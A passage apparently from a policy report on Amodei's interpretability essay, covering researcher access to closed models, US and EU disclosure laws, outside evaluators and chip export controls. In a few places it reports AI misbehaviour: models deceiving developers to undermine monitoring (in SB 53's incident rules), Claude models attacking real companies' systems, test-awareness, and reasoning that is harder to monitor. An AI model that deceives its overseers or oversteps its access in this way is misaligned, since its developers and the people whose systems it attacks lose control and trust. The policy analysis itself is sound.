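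Outside researchers need access to models as well as computing power. Most interpretability methods require a model's weights and internal activity, which the companies with the most powerful models keep private. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that worries about powerful models motivate much of the research, yet outsiders often can't apply the methods to those models. For example, a doctoral student can download Gemma or Qwen and look for signs of deception, but can't do the same with Claude.

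Most of the paper's authors work at universities, and they have a different complaint from Amodei's. He wanted more people to join the field, while they want it to judge its results differently. They call a piece of interpretability research "actionable" if its findings help people decide what to do about something other than interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate. They rate research on two scales:

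- **Concreteness** is how precisely the researchers say what someone should do. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions for changing a model score high.
- **Validation** is how well they have shown that doing it helps.

One study that scores well on both looked at robots that learn from demonstrations. The researchers estimated how each demonstration affected the robot's performance and removed the harmful ones. They got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

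Orgad and colleagues blame academic incentives for the shortage of such work. Researchers can publish a method because it is new, without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and ordinary training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar reasons for testing its methods on practical tasks. Like that team, Orgad and colleagues still see a place for exploratory research, and give examples of early studies that led to useful methods years later.

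It is hard to tell whether more academics have entered the field since the essay. In July 2025 Ho guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide, in companies and universities combined. Orgad and colleagues describe interpretability as a "large and active research area". Both could be right, because part-time researchers and students who write a single paper add to the literature without counting as full-time researchers. Measuring the essay's effect would take at least two counts made the same way, one from before April 2025 and one from after.

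### The rejected workshop

In footnote 9, Amodei complained that mechanistic interpretability sometimes met "substantial cultural resistance" in universities. He had heard that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on what seemed to be a pretext. If the reports were true, he wrote, the decision was short-sighted, especially when academics were looking for ways to stay relevant in AI.

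ICML did host a workshop on actionable interpretability that July, so the conference was not closed to the subject as a whole. Even there, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable, according to Orgad and colleagues. That figure may overstate the problem, since one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count, but these were papers for an event devoted to practical use.

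The mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at ICML in 2024. After ICML rejected it for 2025, its organisers held it at NeurIPS that December, so the rejection delayed the workshop by about five months. ICML's reasons may or may not have been fair, but one conference's decision is weak evidence of resistance across academia, particularly when a conference of similar standing accepted the same subject later that year.

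### Requests for public money

Academics had asked the US government to support interpretability before Amodei did. In March 2025 David Bau of Northeastern University, Goodfire's McGrath and two others sent the government *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), a submission for its planned AI Action Plan. They argue mainly from economic competition, comparing interpretability to biochemistry. Drug companies, they say, lead their industry because they understand genes and chemistry rather than guess at new medicines, and they expect the companies that can explain AI to overtake those that merely train it in the same way.

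Bau and colleagues also warned that American companies were giving China an advantage by keeping their models closed. Researchers trying to understand reasoning models were concentrating on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's reasoning models better. DeepSeek had released R1's weights, while OpenAI gave outsiders no access to its models' internal calculations.

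Their solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that Bau directs. It lets outsiders experiment on a model without being able to copy it:

1. The model's owner keeps the weights on a secure server.
2. A researcher sends the server a program that reads or changes the model's internal activity as it runs.
3. The server runs the program alongside the model and returns the results.
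4. The owner monitors what researchers do and limits how much data they can download.

Someone could use a system like this to repeat the Dallas experiment on a closed model without having the weights. But the model's owner would have to agree, and might still worry that outsiders would learn its secrets or find embarrassing flaws.

Bau and colleagues asked for sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, a working group on interpretability standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and computing resources set aside for interpretability research. Bau had an obvious interest in the NDIF request, but it addresses a real obstacle that Amodei does not discuss in his essay. Academics who join the field would accomplish more if they could study the models that matter most.

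The essay's influence is much clearer in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. The fellow cites Amodei repeatedly, borrows his MRI comparison and makes the same argument that AI is advancing faster than interpretability. The fellow also attributes the forecast of 5 to 10 years for reliable interpretability to "AI companies", but cites only Amodei for it.

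The fellow wanted the government to name interpretability a strategic priority in its next national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to include it in their budget requests, and Congress could provide the money. Besides grants and prizes, the fellow suggested tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, but the memo gives no sums for any of them. The fellow also recommended that agencies and interpretability experts jointly attack AI systems used for national security, then study the weaknesses they find.

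Under the last proposal in the Federation of American Scientists memo, federal agencies would prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work, and would count a lack of understanding as a cost. This would create the kind of customer that Amodei's commercial argument depends on. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one costs $11 million. If an agency expects hidden flaws to cost it $2 million in the opaque system and $500,000 in the interpretable one, the totals are $12 million and $11.5 million, so it should buy the interpretable system. But nobody knows how to estimate the cost of hidden flaws. The memo acknowledges that agencies would first need a way to rank systems by interpretability, and that developing standard measures might be premature.

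### What governments have funded

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a research programme on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, would lead it with help from the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. The plan also proposed making these subjects a priority in the next national plan for AI research, much as the Federation's memo recommended. The Action Plan set no budget for either proposal.

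Amodei deserves little credit for this. The government stopped accepting submissions for the plan in March 2025, more than a month before his essay appeared. Officials may have read the essay while writing the plan, but they already had Bau and colleagues' submission, and the government had raised the problem of opaque AI in its research strategies for years.

The US government was also funding interpretability before the essay appeared. The National Science Foundation awarded $9 million in 2024 to build NDIF, the service that Bau and colleagues later asked the government to keep funding. Goodfire raised more than 16 times as much in its February 2026 round alone. Private investors can give the field far more than this grant did, but they expect a return, and a start-up has little reason to build a shared tool that lets others study closed models for free.

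In July 2025, after Amodei's essay, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Interpretability is one of about a dozen subjects it covers, so only part of the money is likely to go to the research Amodei wanted. Anthropic backed the project, as did Amazon's cloud-computing business, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and several research funders.

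## Disclosure rules for AI developers

In the essay, Amodei asked governments for rules rather than research money. He favored requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability before releasing a model. He opposed a law that would make companies inspect their models' internals, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require.

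The state of the research in 2025 supports Amodei's caution. A legislator requiring internal inspection that spring might well have chosen sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool. But Google DeepMind's team had made research on them a lower priority a month before Amodei's essay, after a simple probe did better at detecting harmful requests. Developers could easily have satisfied a vaguer rule, such as a duty to check every model for deception, with a test that catches almost nothing.

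Amodei expects disclosure to help companies learn from one another and to show outsiders which companies are behaving more responsibly. He calls the resulting competition a "race to the top". For example, one developer might report that it searched a new model's internal activity for signs of deception, while a rival reports only that it questioned the model. Customers, journalists and job applicants could then ask the rival why it did less. This pressure depends on the reports being true, covering the same subjects and being read.

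Within a year of the essay, California and New York had passed disclosure laws and the European Union had published a code of practice.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code (safety and security chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Published July 2025 |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models that sign the code |
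| **What they must publish** | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the code; under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Inspection of internals** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the disclosure rules | Evaluators get access to internal activity "as appropriate" |

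### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend an approach. Anthropic suggested disclosure rules to this group before Amodei wrote his essay. Wiener based his next bill, the less strict SB 53, on the group's final report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law is close to what Amodei wanted, but the work that led to it was under way before he published the essay.

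*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as "very light-touch". The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for their answers. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

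*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, as well as how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. Interpretability work would fit naturally in the framework, but the law doesn't require companies to describe it. The same is true of the report that accompanies each new model, which must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The company can include this information in a system card.

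Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The maximum of $1 million per violation is small for these companies, since even one with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. But the penalty also applies when a company fails to follow its own published framework, so the promises in that document are legally binding.

A company therefore has a reason to promise less. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its compliance framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy that Amodei had in mind when he proposed disclosure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate,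 considers the framework weaker than the voluntary policy and objects that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Calvin also objects that the third version of the voluntary policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 would not have prevented either one. A large developer can weaken even its binding framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers would learn of the change, as Amodei wanted, but they would have to press the developer to reverse it.

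### Incident reports and the incentive to look inside

Under SB 53, developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. An incident counts only if someone dies or is injured, if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk, or if a model has deceived its developer. Under this definition, Anthropic probably didn't have to report that Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real security company's database in 2026. The public learned about the most serious incidents of that summer because the companies chose to disclose them.

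The rule on deception is more relevant to interpretability. A developer must report a model that uses deception to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Examining the model's internals might reveal such deception even when the transcript looks innocent. A developer that inspects its models carefully could therefore have more to report than one that doesn't inspect them.

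California keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027, according to AGORA's copy. This protects careful developers from looking worse than careless ones. But it also prevents outsiders from using the reports to compare companies, and the race to the top is supposed to rely on such comparisons.

The law bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. An interpretability researcher whose job includes assessing such risks could use these channels if a published report left out a worrying result.

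### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul approved a weaker version after pressure from the technology industry, although the bill's sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. The maximum penalties both fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

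Much of the final text matches California's almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has two differences that could matter:

- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects. California asks only for a description of its approach.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The definition of an incident is the same.

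A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can recommend changes to the law. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

The words "in detail" might help the office object to a vague description of a company's tests, but they don't require the company to include interpretability. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary, Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 there was no evidence of how well it worked.

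### The EU code of practice

The EU's code covers more of what an interpretability researcher would need, but requires less of it to be made public. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code's requirements into two tiers, one for all providers of general-purpose models and one, on safety and security, for the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

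The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including, "as appropriate", its activations (its internal activity) and its chain of thought. The code's safety and security chapter doesn't contain the word "interpretability". Evaluators also need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks. Independent outside evaluators should get adequate access on the same basis, although a company can do without them if it can't find anyone qualified or if the model is no riskier than an existing safe one.

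Probes and sparse autoencoders need this kind of access. The phrase "as appropriate" lets a company argue that its evaluators don't need it, and evaluators who do get access to activations don't have to study them. Still, the code comes closer than either American law to treating internal inspection as a normal part of testing.

Two of the code's reporting requirements also address problems that interpretability researchers have identified. Before release, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report that includes the limitations of their safety measures. The code's example is training that makes future bad behaviour harder to detect, which is the danger behind Amodei's footnote 8. Signatories must also report developments that significantly change the risks, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that people find harder to read. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's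 reasoning is harder to monitor would be natural to include.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. Customers and academics usually couldn't compare two companies' full reports as the AI Office could, so in Europe, pressure to improve would have to come mostly from the regulator.

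The regulator has more power to enforce it, since the AI Act could allow a fine of up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, whereas SB 53 would let a company report alarming results and release the model anyway. However, the companies write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so this limit is weaker than it may appear.

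### What readers learn about interpretability

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a lot about safety, but they disclose very different things about interpretability. Anthropic's recent system cards all include interpretability results, such as the effect of suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-6 Astra focus on the model's behaviour and on how well monitors can read its chain of thought. Little is publicly known about what OpenAI can detect from Astra's internal activity.

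Anthropic's documents are more informative about interpretability, but that doesn't show that its models are safer. OpenAI measured and published a serious weakness in its main monitoring method, and disclosure rules are meant to encourage that kind of candour too. Ranking the two companies would mean comparing tests of one model's internals with monitoring tests of another model. The laws could have made comparison easier by requiring every developer to disclose which methods it used to examine its models' internals, what it was looking for and what it found. This would not have mandated any particular method, so it would have been compatible with Amodei's objection to mandatory inspections.

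Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all its full-time employees. SB 53 permits similar redactions in a developer's framework and reports if the developer describes and justifies them.

Anthropic included interpretability results in its system card for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect, so the law is not the reason it publishes them.

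### The dispute over SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before it became law. The company said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state laws, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington. According to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a critical survey of the companies' positions, Anthropic was neutral on the final version of the earlier SB 1047, while Google and Meta opposed it.

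OpenAI wrote to Newsom to object to SB 53. Government Technology reports that the company warned of duplicative and burdensome requirements, and names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Google's own position is less clear. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* lists Google, Meta and Amazon as members of trade groups that opposed the bill, but a company may not share its trade group's position.

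Meta became more favourable to the bill after it passed. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, a company spokesperson calls the law "a positive step". By then, legislators had removed several of the requirements companies disliked.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. He said the company was spreading fear and was largely responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, that Anthropic had supported this exemption, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

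The text of the law mostly supports Amodei. A start-up that trains a very large model must publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up that builds an app on Claude or GPT has no duties under these rules. Sacks had a better argument about the number of state laws, since a company operating in 50 states could face 50 slightly different versions. New York reduced that problem for now by copying most of California's text.

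Anthropic may still have gained from the law, which required fewer changes from it than from a large rival that didn't already publish a safety policy. But Wiener's office pointed out in a press release on the California State Senate's website that Meta, Google and OpenAI had also made voluntary safety commitments, so Anthropic's advantage over its main competitors was probably small.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that disclosure alone was too weak. An earlier committee analysis of SB 53 describes a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that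 these concessions made OpenAI's complaint about stifling innovation look weaker.

The loss of the audits matters most for Amodei's race to the top, which won't work if readers can't tell whether a report is accurate. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could honestly report that its tools had found no sign of deception even if the tools were poor. The audits might not have exposed poor tools either, because they would have checked only whether a company had followed its own safety protocols.

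Amodei later said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was not the reason the final law was weaker. He said that supporting the bill had hurt the company, since AI regulation was very unpopular at the time.

### Anthropic's 2026 proposals

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's policy proposals went beyond disclosure. On 8 July it announced that its Advanced AI Framework had met its goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers. Anthropic describes its policy framework as focused on "blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous AI systems", with independent evaluation as a core element. A government needs evidence that a model is dangerous to block it, so weak methods for inspecting models are a bigger problem under this approach than under disclosure rules alone. By October, Anthropic was also preparing a proposal on the pace of AI development.

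A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, then put the company in conflict with some people who had supported its earlier positions. Calvin acknowledged that the draft contained good provisions but objected that it would override significant parts of state law, including states' power to block dangerous AI systems. He also thought it would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's system. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a similar proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

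This was not a complete reversal, because Anthropic had said it preferred federal rules when it endorsed SB 53, and a single strong federal law could be better than many weak state ones. But in 2025 Amodei had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws when there was no federal standard to replace them. Whether the draft was consistent with that position depends on how much protection its federal rules would have provided. Under its own terms, SB 53 would automatically stop applying where federal law overrides it.

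In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, but defended its overall record and strategy. He also said the race to the top is far more effective when the company setting the example is at the frontier of AI. That view gives Anthropic a reason to keep building more powerful models. It also makes the strategy harder to judge from outside, because the company can justify both its safety measures and its efforts to stay ahead as parts of the same plan.

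### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised a more direct check on Anthropic's claims. In *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Ough (2026) reports that the company would give an outside evaluation team desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings about risks and incidents without editorial control by Anthropic. They could also disclose any access the company had refused them.

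Letting outside evaluators report what access they had could change how readers interpret their findings. A reader will see a finding of no deception very differently if the evaluators add that they could question the model but not record its internal activity. SB 53 requires a company to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but the company writes that summary itself.

One item on Calvin's list shows why an independent account would be useful. After Claude models attacked real companies' systems, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning the error that had left the models connected to the internet. It later retreated from this description. The error was real, but in its own investigation Anthropic also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better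 too.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support for Amodei's plan within hours, and OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments in November. Companies that let evaluators in voluntarily can also end their access. Ough was cautious because AI companies have abandoned safety projects before. OpenAI, for example, announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

To address this weakness, Anthropic plans to publish recommendations by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators' access, including who should pay evaluators and how to protect their independence. Evaluators who depend on a company for money may hesitate to criticise it, even with a written right to publish. For interpretability, the most important detail will be whether the recommendations include access to models' internal activity, which neither American law gives to anyone.

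### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the name doesn't limit the accord to systems more capable than people.

Reuters reported the first deadlines in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

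If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors three years before California's abandoned requirement would have taken effect. But they will have to choose them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to learn how a company works. The company could also choose an auditor whose expertise doesn't match the standards, such as someone who is qualified to check whether managers approved a release but may not be able to judge whether a probe for deception works.

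The accord also lacks the legal force of the state laws. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, while a company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation and its relationship with the administration. That relationship may be worth far more than $1 million to a company that wants government contracts or permission to export its products, but the pressure to comply depends on what the administration chooses to enforce.

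## Chip export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei's third proposal, controls on chip exports to China, is meant to give researchers more time, which disclosure rules don't do. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The US government can therefore hold back Chinese developers by limiting what Nvidia sells them.

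Amodei had long supported such controls because he thinks democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. In the essay, Amodei argues that they could also help interpretability mature in time:

1. Effective controls give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China.
2. As they approach a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the democracies slow down and spend part of the lead on interpretability.
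3. They then build truly powerful AI with better tools for checking it, and still get there before China.
4. Without controls, Amodei expects the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time. Competition between them would then make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

### What a two-year lead would buy

If powerful AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, democracies with a two-year lead could delay it until the end of 2029 by using the whole lead. The earliest date in Amodei's range for a working "MRI for AI" is April 2030, which would still be about four months too late. With a one-year lead, it would be 16 months too late. Amodei also wants to use only part of the lead, so that the democracies still reach powerful AI first.

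The argument works better combined with his other proposals, which are meant to speed up interpretability. The table compares the average pace the field would need from April 2025 with the pace he assumed.

| Length of the delay | Powerful AI arrives | Pace needed if the MRI is five years' work | Pace needed if it is ten years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2027 | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
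| Six months | Mid-2028 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| One year | End of 2028 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Two years | End of 2029 | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

If the MRI takes five years to build at the current pace, the field would have to work almost twice as fast to finish in time without a delay, but only about 7% faster with a two-year delay. That supports Amodei's claim that a lead could decide whether the tool is ready. If the MRI takes ten years, the field would have to double its pace even with the full two-year delay.

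Time gained just before powerful AI arrives might also be more useful than the same amount of time earlier. Researchers could test their tools on models close to the ones they were worried about, and companies could move staff and computing power from building new models to studying existing ones. AI systems that can do research might speed up the work further, as Nanda has suggested. But nobody knows whether extra resources would produce progress in interpretability that quickly.

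### How far behind Chinese models are

In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, a shorter lead than the one or two years Amodei hoped for. If the lead was six months and the democracies used half of it for interpretability, researchers would gain three months.

The true gap could be larger, because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. It could also vary by task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same software vulnerabilities that testers had gotten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find. This is weak evidence about the overall gap, since several older and weaker American models could find them too.

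The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't show how well chip controls work. Without them, American companies might have stayed ahead anyway, or China might have caught up. A lead can also vanish if someone steals the leading model's weights, although the thief would still need many chips to run millions of copies.

### American chip policy since April 2025

Amodei said "effective and well-enforced" controls could give democracies a lead. The United States has changed its controls so often that his claim has hardly had a fair test.

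When Amodei published the essay, the most ambitious American policy was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers that determined the licence requirements for advanced chips. Anthropic supported the rule and proposed ways to strengthen it, which included moving countries between tiers based on their security and smuggling risks and giving enforcement agencies more money, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the government didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts still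 applied.

Policy on direct sales to China changed more often. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the American limits for China. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Late in 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in which the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says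 Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His department may not have caused the slow start, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

China was also restricting the trade. In August it allowed the first H200 deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, deciding on each import licence separately. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American licences were understood to let each company buy up to 100,000 chips, though most had to stay outside mainland China.

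Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the tariff applied to all of them, the US government collected about $600 million. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before.

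### Smuggling and rented chips

Even with a ban on direct sales, Chinese developers can use smuggled American chips or rent time on chips in other countries over the internet. Both weaken the security buffer, which depends on how much computing power Chinese developers can use, wherever the chips are.

The largest recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion. Schifrin's *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) describes a public dispute over the case, in which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

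Two days after that report, the Commerce Department announced a rule on rented chips. According to a press release from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster into small ones.

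Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government sees a risk of smuggling there. Customers with American parent companies are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

This rule comes closer to what the security buffer requires than anything else the administration has done, because it covers the use of chips as well as their sale. It is too new to have had a measurable effect. It will be hard to enforce, since a Chinese company could rent computing power through an intermediary and the exporter might not know the real customer.

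On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated ten days earlier. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators of both parties asked about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

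### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia first publicly attacked Anthropic's position in May 2025, after Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales", as Fortune reported, and said American companies should concentrate on innovation. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition instead of earning its lead.

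Nvidia had a point about Anthropic's motives, since controls that weaken Chinese developers also weaken Anthropic's competitors. But Nvidia makes money when it sells chips to China, so both companies have a financial interest in the policy. The argument about smuggling has gone against Nvidia. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. His testimony confirms the smuggling problem, though not the stories about lobsters and baby bumps that were meant to illustrate it.

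Huang's more serious argument is that the United States gains influence in the long run when the world, including China, builds AI on American technology. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he thinks restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, build a protected market. Huawei would then have guaranteed customers and the money to improve its chips, and China would eventually stop needing Nvidia. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he repeated his case for selling to China in remarks prepared for Congress.

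Chinese-made chips were already taking over the home market by August 2026, which fits Huang's prediction. However, China kept H200 imports low even after the United States approved them. A government that turns away American chips to build its own industry will probably do so whether or not Washington restricts sales. Huang could reply that years of American controls persuaded China that it needed its own industry, and that is hard to disprove.

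The two sides are also considering different time periods. Amodei needs the controls to work for only a few years, until democracies have built powerful AI safely. Suppose the controls set China back a year until 2029 but leave it with better chips in 2032 than it would otherwise have had. They would help if powerful AI arrives in 2028, but backfire if it arrives in 2035. Amodei would also stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which should make it harder for Huawei to catch up in either case.

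Huang also doesn't share Amodei's reason for wanting more time. A security buffer would have little value to him because he doesn't think there is a great danger to prepare for. In September 2026, both men spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Amodei wanted the industry to check its own record, while Huang said that no new laws were needed and advised people to run as fast as they could, according to *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang also challenged Amodei's warnings about AI there.

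### Does talk of a race make slowing down harder?

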